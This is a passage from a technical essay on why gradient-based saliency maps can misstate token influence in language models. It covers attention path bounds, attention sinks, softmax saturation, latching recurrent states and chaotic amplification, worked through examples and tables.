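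The sum runs over all paths from token $i$ to the last position, and $k_\ell$ is the path's position after layer $\ell$. The term $\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk}$ is the attention weight from position $j$ to position $k$ in that layer, and $\beta^{(\ell)}$ is a constant representing normalisation. The term $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. It represents the residual connection, which carries a vector forward unchanged. The constant $C$ combines the steepest slope of the feed-forward networks with the remaining normalisation steps, and is the same for all tokens.

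Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, extend the bound to layers with $H$ heads:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v^{(L)}_j}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\le C_{\max}^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}+\delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}\Big).$$

Here $v^{(L)}_j$ is the vector at position $j$ after the last layer, and $C_{\max}$ limits how far the weight matrices and feed-forward network of any one layer can stretch a vector. (The printed theorem divides the residual term by $H$, but the proof adds it up over the heads, which gives back 1.)

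A tiny upper bound of this kind can prove that an output is insensitive to a token, but even a large one can't prove that the token has influence. The bound adds up the sizes of the paths, whereas the gradient adds up matrices that may cancel. A head's value matrix may also discard the direction in which the token differs from its alternatives.

Even proofs of insensitivity will be rare in a large model, because the bound becomes so large. In the multi-head bound, the weights at each position add up to $H+1$, so the path sums for all input tokens add up to $(H+1)^L$. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads in each of 126 layers, so this total is about $10^{266}$ before the constant is included. The bound is more useful for understanding what the gradient depends on than for calculating a value.

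Both derivations also treat the attention weights as fixed. In a real model, changing a token also changes the weights, and the full gradient includes that effect. If $o$ is a head's current output, raising the comparison score of position $k$ shifts the output at a rate of $\alpha_k(v_k-o)$, where $v_k$ is the value vector there. The bound omits this term, so a tiny path sum proves insensitivity only for a copy of the model with frozen attention. According to the 2024 paper, the derivation could include the missing terms, but the result would be much more complicated.

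### Why early tokens have more paths

Three tokens and two layers are enough to show how the causal mask favours early positions. With uniform attention, position 1 attends only to itself, position 2 gives weight 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, and position 3 gives weight 1/3 to each of the three. If we ignore residual connections at first, the weight of a path is the product of its attention weights.

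| Token | Paths to position 3 and their weights | Total, attention only | Total, half residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→1→3: 6/18; 1→2→3: 3/18; 1→3→3: 2/18 | 11/18 ≈ 0.61 | 23/72 ≈ 0.32 |
| 2 | 2→2→3: 3/18; 2→3→3: 2/18 | 5/18 ≈ 0.28 | 17/72 ≈ 0.24 |
| 3 | 3→3→3: 2/18 | 2/18 ≈ 0.11 | 32/72 ≈ 0.44 |

With attention alone, the earliest token has more than five times the weight of the latest, even though position 3 attends equally to all three tokens in each layer. A fading recurrent memory gives more weight to recent tokens. This difference may partly explain why Mamba and the transformer were vulnerable to noise at opposite ends of the input in Wang and colleagues' image experiment.

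Depth strengthens the bias toward the first token because each layer of uniform attention halves the average distance between that token and the source of a signal. After 24 such layers over 2,048 tokens, the first token holds more than 99.98 per cent of the path weight. Barbero and colleagues (2024) prove that, in the limit of infinitely many layers and with suitable constants, the output depends only on the first token.

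Residual connections have the opposite effect. When each layer is an equal mixture of attention and unchanged input, as in the last column of the table, the last token ranks highest. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the exact path weights for uniform attention with any such mixture, and argues that they explain why language models often retrieve facts less well from the middle of a long text than from either end. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, the formula ranked positions in almost exactly the same order as the measured Jacobian norms (rank correlation 0.99). Removing the rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, made almost no difference.

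In a long text, the formula's weights fall from the first token to the second-to-last, then jump at the last token. With an equal mixture over 24 layers, the path that stays at the last position throughout has a weight of only $(1/2)^{24}\approx6\times10^{-8}$, so the second arm of the U-shape is visible only on a logarithmic scale. Any broader preference for recent text, such as the last sentence or page, has to come from training or from the position embeddings.

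The paths in the table also differ in whether the last position can control them. Token 1 has a weight of 11/18, of which 3/18 arrives through token 2. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway, and prove a bound like those above for any two positions and any two layers. A position can attend less to token 1 directly, but it can reduce the content that arrives through token 2 only by attending less to token 2 as a whole. Attention weights in the last layers can therefore point to a token that only passed the information on. The gradient at the input embedding adds up the direct and indirect paths, which is a good reason to prefer it to a map of attention weights.

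### Distance profiles of trained models

Trained models do not attend uniformly. Chowdhury averaged Jacobian norms over 200 texts of 2,048 tokens in the trained Qwen2-0.5B and still found the broad U-shape, with sharp spikes added. When the texts consisted of unrelated 300-token excerpts, the spikes appeared at the boundaries between excerpts. A high gradient norm at the start of a new document may therefore reflect how the model handles boundaries, regardless of what the document contains.

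Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced uniform attention with the average attention of trained models and estimated how strongly each layer relies on its residual connection. They compared the resulting path weights with measured gradients in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far weight would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other. The distance averaged 0.62 for paths through attention alone and 0.09 once they included the estimated residual strengths. Mixing attention and the residual connection equally in every layer did about as badly as attention alone. The path weights also matched the profile obtained by blanking out tokens, so gradients and the effects of blanking out tokens vary similarly with position when averaged over a corpus,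 though this doesn't establish whether the score of any one sentence is right.

The same paper explains why deep models do not collapse onto the first token. The outcome depends on the total attention mixing across layers. Collapse still comes eventually if each layer mixes a fixed share, but later tokens keep some weight at any depth if the shares shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Real models have a finite number of layers, so they may stop well short of full collapse.

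*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that a prediction's dependence on earlier tokens falls slowly with distance, close to a power law, and more slowly in larger models. Under a power law, each doubling of the distance divides the dependence by the same factor. With an exponent of 1, chosen for illustration, the dependence would fall by a factor of 1,000 between 1 token back and 1,000 tokens back. Over the same distance, the reduction factor from exponential decay in the median Gated DeltaNet head of Qwen3.8-27B is billions of times larger. In a model that combines attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, most of a distant token's gradient probably passes through the attention layers.

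The shape of a profile depends on which output is studied. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare reading a text's representation from the last position with averaging over all positions. The bound for the last position uses one path weight per token, while the bound for the average uses each token's path weights to every position. They argue that averaging is more robust to over-squashing, and it did better in their retrieval tests. But averaging does not make the weights more even. In the attention-only example above, it gives the three tokens weights of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, because the first token reaches every position and the last reaches only itself.

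If the output is poorly chosen, its gradients can be unrelated to the model's predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) measures the average gradient norm at each distance, using as its output the sum of all the vocabulary logits, averaged over the last 20 positions. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and the sum of the logits measures only this shared amount. The profile may still indicate how well signals travel through the network, which is the paper's purpose. To find what a prediction depends on, an auditor should use a logit difference or a log probability, because a shared shift doesn't affect either.

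### Attention sinks

In many trained models, most heads direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues (2025) found that 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78 per cent in the 405B model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, measured over the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

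They argue that sinks limit mixing between tokens. In a head of Gemma 7B that they examined closely, the first token's value vector was unusually small. When that head attends to the first token, it adds almost nothing to the position's vector, and the residual connection carries the existing content forward. The head therefore has little effect until something in the text activates it. Small models they trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as they trained on longer contexts. This fits the idea that models need to limit mixing more when they have more tokens to mix.

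In a direct test of this idea, changing "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare had effects that spread much further through Gemma's internal vectors when the text lacked the special opening marker that normally serves as the sink. The comparison may exaggerate the sink's effect, because a model can depend on this marker for other reasons. In a smaller model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it made predictions much worse, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

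Attention sinks can mislead attribution in two ways. First, a token can have a large attention weight, and therefore a large path weight, while contributing almost nothing. Second, deleting an opening marker that is the same in every text may change the output more than deleting any piece of evidence, even though the marker carries no information about the content. The causal mask prevents the first position from attending to later ones, so the marker's internal vectors are also the same in every text. An auditor should keep such markers in the text but exclude them from the ranking.

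### Where trained transformers amplify

Path weights describe how a signal spreads over positions, but not how much each layer stretches it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured this stretching by estimating the norm of each block's Jacobian in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They repeated the measurements on Phi-4-mini and got similar results.

The norm of the feed-forward network was above 1 in every layer. On average, the network stretched perturbations in random directions in all but the first few layers. The norm of attention, computed over the whole sequence at once, was also above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

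To explain the stretching in attention, Jaca and colleagues split a head's response to a small change $\delta X$ in its inputs into two terms:

$$\delta Y=\underbrace{(\delta A)\,X\,W_VW_O}_{\text{routing}}+\underbrace{A\,(\delta X)\,W_VW_O}_{\text{mixing}} .$$

$A$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. Mixing transmits the change while the attention weights are held fixed, and the over-squashing bounds include only this part. Routing is the effect of the change on the attention weights. It would vanish if each position gave all its attention to one token, but the measured weights were far from that extreme, so routing stayed active.

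The paper attributes all amplification beyond the size of the weight matrices to routing, on the grounds that mixing only takes averages. This is correct at any single position, but mixing can also amplify a change over the whole sequence. If all $N$ positions attend only to the first token, a change there reaches each of them at full strength. The norm of the combined change is then $\sqrt N$ times the original, although no position has changed by more than the first token did. Attention sinks bring real models close to this case. The square-root growth may therefore partly reflect copying, and it does not show that one output becomes more sensitive to a distant token as the context gets longer.

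Normalisation counteracts the stretching. For a vector $x$ with $D$ coordinates, the Jacobian of the usual normalisation step, before any learned scaling, is

$$J_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\sqrt D}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I-\frac{xx^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of a perturbation that points along $x$, and the fraction in front scales the rest. Normalisation shrinks the perturbation in proportion if earlier layers have made $x$ large, and magnifies it if $x$ is small. The residual connection bypasses this step by adding the identity matrix to the block's Jacobian, so a perturbation continues to later layers even where normalisation has kept it out of the block. Multiplying the norms of all the blocks' Jacobians would greatly overstate the gradient, because consecutive blocks rarely stretch the same direction most. Jaca and colleagues also followed perturbations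 of finite size through the layers ("When a large gradient overstates an influence") and into generated text ("Influence that passes through generated text").

A Lyapunov exponent requires a repeated step, but an ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, Tomihari and Karakida (2025) studied networks that apply a single attention layer repeatedly, mostly to solve Sudoku puzzles. The most accurate networks had a maximal exponent slightly above zero, at about 0.1 per pass, and networks without normalisation did not reach high accuracy. At that rate, a small difference grows about fivefold over the 16 passes used in training. In an untrained layer with normalisation, the Jacobian's norm stayed roughly constant as the number of tokens increased, which is further reason to doubt that the square-root growth applies to whole layers.

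These networks had no causal mask, position embeddings or feed-forward blocks, so the value of 0.1 may not apply to a language model. The value is also a rate per pass, not per token. A standard transformer with 32 layers has 32 chances to amplify a difference in one reading of a text, whether of 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

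## When a small gradient hides a real influence

A saliency map shades each token by the size of its gradient, and over a long input the early tokens often appear blank. The model may have ignored them, or it may have used an early token to reach a decision and then kept that decision in a state that no longer responds to small changes. In both cases the gradient is close to zero and correctly measures local sensitivity, but replacing the token changes the output only in the second case.

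### A stored bit

A single recurrent unit can produce the second case. Let its state start at 0 and follow

$$h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1}+x_t),$$

where the first input $x_1$ is +1 or −1 and all later inputs are 0. After an input of +1 the state runs through 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95 and settles near 0.96, where $\tanh(2h)=h$. After −1 it settles near −0.96. The first input therefore decides the outcome at every distance. Its gradient is

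$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_1}=(1-h_1^2)\prod_{t=2}^{T}2\,(1-h_t^2).$$

Near 0.96, each factor in the product is about 0.166, so the gradient shrinks roughly sixfold per step. A linear memory with the update $h_t=h_{t-1}/6+x_t$ has almost the same gradients, but the influence of its first input really does fade.

| Steps $T$ | Stored bit: gradient at $x_1=1$ | Stored bit: effect of switching +1 to −1 | Linear memory: gradient | Linear memory: effect of the same switch |
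|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.82 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | $8.4\times10^{-4}$ | 1.91 | $7.7\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ |
| 10 | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | 1.92 | $9.9\times10^{-8}$ | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $8\times10^{-78}$ | 1.92 | $9\times10^{-78}$ | $2\times10^{-77}$ |

(The effects are given as sizes, without their sign.)

Given enough steps, any positive $x_1$ ends near 0.96 and any negative one near −0.96, so the final state is a step function of $x_1$. The function is flat at the stored bit's two values, +1 and −1, and very steep at 0, where the slope is $2^{T-1}$, or 512 after ten steps. The path used by integrated gradients with a zero baseline approaches this steep region ("Integrated gradients and methods that propagate finite changes").

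Stronger evidence can even have a smaller gradient. If $x_1$ is 2 instead of 1, the unit stores the same bit and reaches the flat region sooner. After ten steps, the gradient is about a sixteenth of its value for $x_1=1$.

### Why reliable storage flattens the gradient

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a unit of this form and argued that any network that stores a bit this way faces the same problem. They call such storage latching and require it to survive noise in later inputs. The example unit meets this requirement because, once it holds a bit, later inputs smaller than about 0.53 in size cannot flip it, however many there are.

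To resist noise, the update has to pull nearby states together. Otherwise small deviations from noise would grow and could eventually push the state to the wrong value. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the derivative of the update is above 1 in size throughout a region, some nearby states move apart there. In *Credit Assignment through Time*, Bengio and Frasconi state as a theorem that while the state stays latched in a region where the derivative is below 1, the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one goes to zero. This happens because a gradient measures the effect of a small change to the early state, and the update erases small changes whether or not they come from noise.

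They were concerned with training. In one experiment, gradient descent had to learn only the first few inputs to a single unit, and it failed more often as the sequence grew. An auditor meets the problem in a network that has already learned to store the bit, which networks can learn to do despite vanishing gradients. *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies* trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and found evidence against the belief that vanishing or exploding gradients lead to poor long-term learning. It also found that latching doesn't fully describe the dynamics that networks learn, so the stored bit is one mechanism among several.

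Some memories avoid the trade-off by giving up resistance to noise. A linear memory with $a=1$ keeps its gradient at 1, but it also accumulates every later disturbance. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers are closer to this case than to the tanh unit. For fixed inputs, their update is linear in the state, so if a layer has kept an early token's contribution, the gradient along that route has survived too. An LSTM, by contrast, can latch because its gates depend on its own output. A language model can also hold a decision by generating it as text and reading it back, as "Influence that passes through generated text" discusses.

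### An LSTM that used evidence its saliency map missed

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for this failure in LSTMs. They generated 100-step sequences of random noise with 100 features per step. They then added 1 to a block of features over a range of steps for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The network had to classify each sequence after the last step. Because the researchers knew where the evidence was, they could check whether the gradients highlighted it.

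| Steps with evidence | LSTM accuracy | Saliency overlap | Distance from ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 1.003 |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.985 |

The second row is better evidence of a misleading map than the first, which the paper uses as its main illustration. In the first row, the LSTM's accuracy of 53.4 per cent is close to chance, so it had probably learned nothing from the early evidence, and a map that shows no importance there may be correct. In the second row, the LSTM named the class correctly in 98.6 per cent of cases, which it could only do by using the middle steps, yet the overlap was still zero. A sample map for this task shows importance only in the last few steps, which contained only noise.

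The two measures are less informative than they look. Overlap here is the weighted Jaccard similarity, which compares two maps entry by entry and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Ismail and colleagues compute it between the saliency map and the absolute values of the input, including the noise. It is therefore near zero whenever the gradients are small, even if the largest ones are in the right place. The distance has a similar weakness, since a map of zeros would score exactly 1. The sample maps are more convincing because they show how the gradients differ from step to step within one input.

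Ismail and colleagues blame the forget gate, which scales down the cell state at each step. That can't fully explain the result for the middle box, because a gate that erased the evidence would also have ruined the accuracy. Their formula also multiplies by the slope of the output's tanh at every step, but along the cell state that slope enters only once, when the network reads the cell out. A latched state would explain both the high accuracy and the blank map, but they didn't test for one.

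A second experiment, which came closer to measuring finite effects, used brain scans of people doing a task and then resting. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, yet more than 70 per cent of the features ranked in the top tenth by an LSTM's gradients came from that period. Removing that top tenth cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the features that ranked highest in a different network, which could attend directly to earlier steps, cut the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The LSTM therefore relied on features that were ranked too low by its own gradients.

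### Saturated attention

Transformers have no recurrent state to latch, but the softmax in an attention head has flat regions of its own. Suppose a user asks a model for the payment date in a contract, and a head at the last position has to choose between the payment clause and the delivery clause. The word "payment" in the question gives the first clause a comparison score of 10 and the second a score of 0. The head then puts 0.99995 of its attention on the payment clause. The derivative of this weight with respect to its score is

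$$0.99995\times(1-0.99995)\approx 4.5\times10^{-5}.$$

If the user had written "delivery" and the two scores had swapped, the head would have copied the other date. The gradient predicts that the weight on the payment clause would fall by about 0.0009, but it would actually fall by almost 1.

The date itself keeps its gradient because it reaches the output through the value vector, and the derivative along that route is the attention weight, which is close to 1. Saturation therefore hides the influence of tokens that determine where a head attends more than the influence of tokens it copies. In a long document, the hidden tokens could be headings, defined terms or the words of the question. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) notes that the softmax derivatives vanish for all tokens once one score dominates, so the gradient gives little indication of which other passage could have received the head's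 attention.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such errors in a trained model, Pythia-12B. They used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one internal vector, such as the key at one position, with its value from a different prompt. They then made the replacements and compared the rankings. The gradient estimates ranked many keys and queries with large real effects far too low, and many of these had caused a large change in attention. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, removed many of the errors and required less than two extra forward passes. Saturation may affect an input token's gradient less than the gradients of these internal vectors, because the token's gradient also passes through the value vectors and the residual connections.

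Kramár and colleagues also found small estimates that were not caused by flat regions. These can occur when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Of three badly underestimated components that this method recovered, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

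Duplicate evidence can flatten attention too. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the derivative of an output $z$ with respect to the comparison score $a_j$ as

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=\alpha_j\sum_{k\ne j}\alpha_k\,(g_j-g_k),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The sum is small if one position has nearly all the weight, as in the payment example. It is also small if the weight is spread over several positions with similar contributions, because then $g_j-g_k$ is close to zero. A head that attends equally to two statements of the same date is in this second situation. When one score falls, the softmax moves the weight to the other statement and the output hardly changes.

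Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. As with the contract that gives its payment date twice, the small gradient is misleading only about the effect of suppressing both scores. To approximate this joint effect, they recompute the softmax with a flatter distribution during the backward pass, though they acknowledge that the joint effect is not always the right target.

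It's unclear how much of the trouble with gradient attribution comes from the softmax. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) summarises Edin and colleagues as claiming that softmax saturation is a major cause, but Edin and colleagues' own results for input tokens point mostly to other causes. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring tokens from question-answering prompts and measured the effect on the output. With Llama-3.2 3B, their method scored 0.72 with or without its softmax correction, but 0.49 without its special treatment of normalisation layers and 0.47 without its correction for multiplied inputs. The softmax correction mattered more in some other models and datasets, but its effect was usually the smallest of the three.

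### Why second derivatives do not rescue a flat region

Activation functions can also be flat. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that outputs $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$. At $x_1=x_2=0$ the output and both gradients are 0, but raising $x_1$ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. A zero gradient therefore doesn't rule out a finite effect. In this example, though, the effect requires a different input, and the actual inputs contributed nothing because the unit was off. The stored bit is a stronger case against gradients because there the actual input produced the actual output.

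Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, and say that these remain informative when gradients vanish. This is true at a turning point, such as $x=0$ for the function $x^2$, where the slope is 0 but the second derivative is 2. In a flat region, both derivatives are close to zero. For the smooth activation $\log(1+e^z)$ at $z=-10$, both are about $4.5\times10^{-5}$. In the stored-bit example, the second derivative also shrinks about sixfold per step.

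Another component of HETA masks each token, reruns the model and measures how much the predicted distribution changes. Because this is a finite effect rather than a gradient, the component could detect a stored bit. HETA then multiplies the change by an estimate of how much attention flows from the token to the output, so a token with little estimated flow can still score low. HETA's test results are in "What direct comparisons of the methods show".

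### A first segment with under 0.01 per cent

Readers can easily mistake low sensitivity for disuse, as a figure in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* shows. Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022) tested XLNet on judging whether a document supports a given statement. XLNet is a transformer that reads a long text in segments and keeps the internal vectors of earlier text in a memory. They computed the gradient norm of the loss for every token in 128 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and scaled the norms to add up to 1 in each document. With segments of 128 tokens, the last segment received 53.4 per cent of the total and the first less than 0.01 per cent. An even split over eight segments would have given each 12.5 per cent.

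This is good evidence that the loss was insensitive to small changes in the first segment. The scaled norms can't be negative, so an average below 0.01 per cent over 128 documents means no single document's share was above 1.28 per cent. Qin and colleagues go further and conclude that XLNet does not make full use of distant text. That may be true, but a model could produce the same figure if it had inferred something from the first segment and stored it in a form that small changes to the segment would not alter.

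The accuracy results don't show whether XLNet used the first segment. With 128-token segments, the memory raised its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 29.95 to 32.94. Earlier text therefore helped somewhat, but the whole gain could have come from the segment just before the last. Nobody removed or replaced the first segment alone, and the study doesn't establish which documents had relevant evidence there. It is quite plausible that XLNet didn't use the first segment, because its F1 score was low even compared with the 48.96 that RoBERTa, a model with no long-range mechanism, scored on the same task.

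The figure also depends on XLNet's design. Its memory was one segment long, so information could move forward by only one segment per layer and needed at least seven of the model's 12 layers to get from the first segment to the eighth. In an ordinary transformer, the last position can attend directly to the first token in any layer, so the figure is a poor guide to the gradients of current language models.

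### Rescaling and rounding

Dividing each score by the typical score at that position can't correct for distance in general. In the table for the stored bit, the stored bit and the linear memory have almost the same gradient at 100 steps, so any rescaling that depends only on distance gives them almost the same corrected score. Their true effects are 1.92 and about $2\times10^{-77}$. Fitting the correction to one model doesn't help, because a network can contain both kinds of unit.

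Scaling the scores to add up to 1, as Qin and colleagues did, multiplies every score in a document by the same number. This makes documents easier to compare but does not change the ratio between the scores of near and distant tokens. Dividing each score by the average for its position shows whether the output is unusually sensitive to a token for its position. An auditor could use this to choose passages for closer testing, but a high corrected score is not an estimate of finite effect.

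A computer may also round a very small gradient to zero. Park and Sokół, in *On asymptotic learning signals in recurrent networks*, note that a gradient has to fit within a limited dynamic range. The stored bit's gradient rounds to zero after 11 steps in float16 and after about 60 in float32. The bfloat16 format covers nearly the same range as float32 but keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weak path's contribution can disappear when the program adds it to a strong one. For example, adding 0.003 to 1 in bfloat16 gives exactly 1.

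Multiplying the output by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing the scores by it afterwards can prevent underflow if the whole signal fits within the range of the number format. Over longer distances, the program can instead rescale the backward signal at each step and record the factors. Both techniques recover the gradient as defined, which is $8\times10^{-78}$ for the stored bit at 100 steps.

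## When a large gradient overstates an influence

The stored bit had a tiny gradient and a large effect. The opposite error occurs when a network amplifies small differences but its output is bounded. The gradient then keeps growing with distance, while the real effect of any change stays within the output's range. In a linear memory, a huge gradient means a huge effect because the state can grow without limit. In a language model, by contrast, probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the normalisation step before the output matrix keeps every logit within a finite range.

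The error matters when a gradient is used to estimate the effect of a replacement, which is common because it takes less compute than making the replacement. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), for example, scores each token of a response by how much a reward model's rating would change if a reference embedding took its place. To avoid a separate run for each token, it estimates this change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. This estimate is reliable only if the replacement lies within the linear range.

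### How fast the linear range shrinks

Suppose small differences grow at an average rate $\lambda$ per step, so that a change of size $\delta$ becomes roughly $e^{\lambda n}\delta$ after $n$ steps. If the output can vary only within a range of width $D$, this prediction is impossible once it exceeds $D$. The linear range therefore satisfies, roughly,

$$\delta_{\text{lin}}\lesssim D\,e^{-\lambda n}.$$

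This is an upper limit, and curvature can make the true range smaller. Setting the limit equal to the size $d$ of a real replacement gives the distance beyond which the gradient cannot be right about it:

$$n^*\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{d}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01 per token, an output range of 10 logits and a replacement of size 1, this distance, $n^*$, is about 230 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the linear range is below 0.0005. Doubling the output range adds only 69 tokens to $n^*$.

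### The logistic map

A one-line system shows the whole effect. The logistic map

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

keeps any number between 0 and 1 inside that interval. If we write $x_0=\sin^2\theta$, each step doubles the angle, because $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2 2\theta$. After $n$ steps,

$$x_n=\sin^2(2^n\theta),\qquad \frac{dx_n}{dx_0}=2^n\,\frac{\sin(2^{n+1}\theta)}{\sin 2\theta}.$$

The Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and after 30 steps a typical derivative is about $10^9$. A graph of $x_{30}$ against $x_0$ has 537 million peaks, each rising from 0 to 1 and falling back. The gradient is the slope at one point on one of these peaks, so it doesn't predict the effect of changing $x_0$ by more than the peak's width.

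Starting from $x_0=0.3$, the map reaches $x_{30}\approx0.950$, where the derivative is $5.1\times10^8$.

| Change in $x_0$ | Change in $x_{30}$ predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-11}$ | +0.0051 | +0.0050 |
| $10^{-10}$ | +0.051 | +0.038 |
| $10^{-9}$ | +0.51 | −0.61 |
| $10^{-8}$ | +5.1 | −0.72 |
| 0.1 | $+5.1\times10^{7}$ | −0.17 |

Although the derivative is exact in every row, the output change it predicts has the wrong sign by the third row and is impossible by the fourth.

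For changes much larger than $10^{-9}$, the output's current value is a better guide than the gradient to whether the output will rise or fall. Only about 14 per cent of the curve lies above the current value of 0.95, so roughly six in seven large changes lower the output, even though the gradient is positive.

### Sign and ranking

Suppose the example also has a steady memory $y$, and the output is $x_{30}+y$. Token A is real evidence and adds 0.5 to $y$, while token B only shifts $x_0$ by $10^{-6}$. A linear estimate gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of about 510, but B can't raise the output by more than 0.05 or lower it by more than 0.95.

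Token A's own score is just as fragile. If A also shifts $x_0$ by $-10^{-8}$, its score becomes $0.5-5.1=-4.6$, but its actual effect is still positive, at about +0.21.

The same thing happens in a state with many dimensions. After enough steps, one direction has usually grown far more than the rest, and the product of step Jacobians is close to

$$J_T\cdots J_{s+1}\approx\sigma_1\,u_1v_1^{\mathsf T},$$

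where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, $v_1$ is the early direction that grows most, and $u_1$ is the direction it ends in. The gradient at the early state is then roughly

$$\nabla_{h_s}F\approx\sigma_1\,(u_1\cdot\nabla_{h_T}F)\,v_1 .$$

The choice of output affects only the number in brackets. If an auditor computes one map for "March" and another for "April", the two maps will give distant tokens nearly the same relative scores, though all the signs may be reversed. If the two largest exponents differ by 0.005 per token, the leading direction is about 150 times stronger than the next after 1,000 tokens. A token that acts through a less amplified direction therefore gets a score dominated by its small component along $v_1$. That score would fairly describe the token's effect in a linear system, but in a bounded system the real effect along $v_1$ stopped growing much earlier.

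### What is proved about chaotic networks

In a chaotic network, gradients keep growing while the state stays bounded. Mikhaeil and colleagues prove that if a recurrent network has a chaotic attractor, the Jacobian between two states grows exponentially with the number of time steps between them, for almost every starting state that leads to the attractor. The loss gradients also diverge. On the attractor, the exponential growth follows from the definition of chaos, which requires a positive Lyapunov exponent. Oseledets' theorem, a standard result on products of matrices along a trajectory, extends the result to almost all the states that converge to the attractor.

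The theorem covers LSTMs, so gates do not stop Jacobians from growing exponentially if the trained network is chaotic. It also covers networks that receive external input, such as text. An irregular trajectory alone does not imply exponential growth. The same paper proves that for quasi-periodic motion, which never repeats but is not chaotic, Jacobians may grow or shrink, but not exponentially.

For training, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend resetting the network to the true state at intervals of about $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time a small difference takes to double. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, reproduced it well with resets every 30 steps and poorly with resets every 5 or 200. Clipping the gradients did much worse than well-timed resets. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per token, the doubling distance is 69 tokens, which gives an auditor a rough sense of scale.

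It is hard to say how much of this applies to text. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely long sequences, and Mikhaeil and colleagues note that it may be unclear how best to define a Lyapunov spectrum for language. Mamba's state updates can't be chaotic in this sense because their Lyapunov exponent is never positive. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) keeps selected exponents close to zero during training, which would also widen the linear range, but an auditor usually receives a model that is already trained.

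Metz, Freeman and colleagues found the same failure outside language in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021). In one experiment, they simulated a four-legged robot controlled by a neural network and differentiated the loss through the simulation. Over a few steps, the loss varied smoothly with the network's parameters. Over more steps, it became so jagged that the slope at one point was not a useful guide to the loss nearby. They traced the exploding gradients to the step Jacobians, which had many eigenvalues larger than 1. When they multiplied the initial weights by 0.01, most eigenvalues moved close to 1 and the gradients did not explode.

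Training with gradients through all 400 steps failed completely, even after an extensive search for good settings. Cutting the backward signal at regular intervals worked, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. The gradients were formally "correct" throughout. These gradients were for parameters rather than input tokens, but the mathematics of the Jacobian product is the same.

### Averaging over noise

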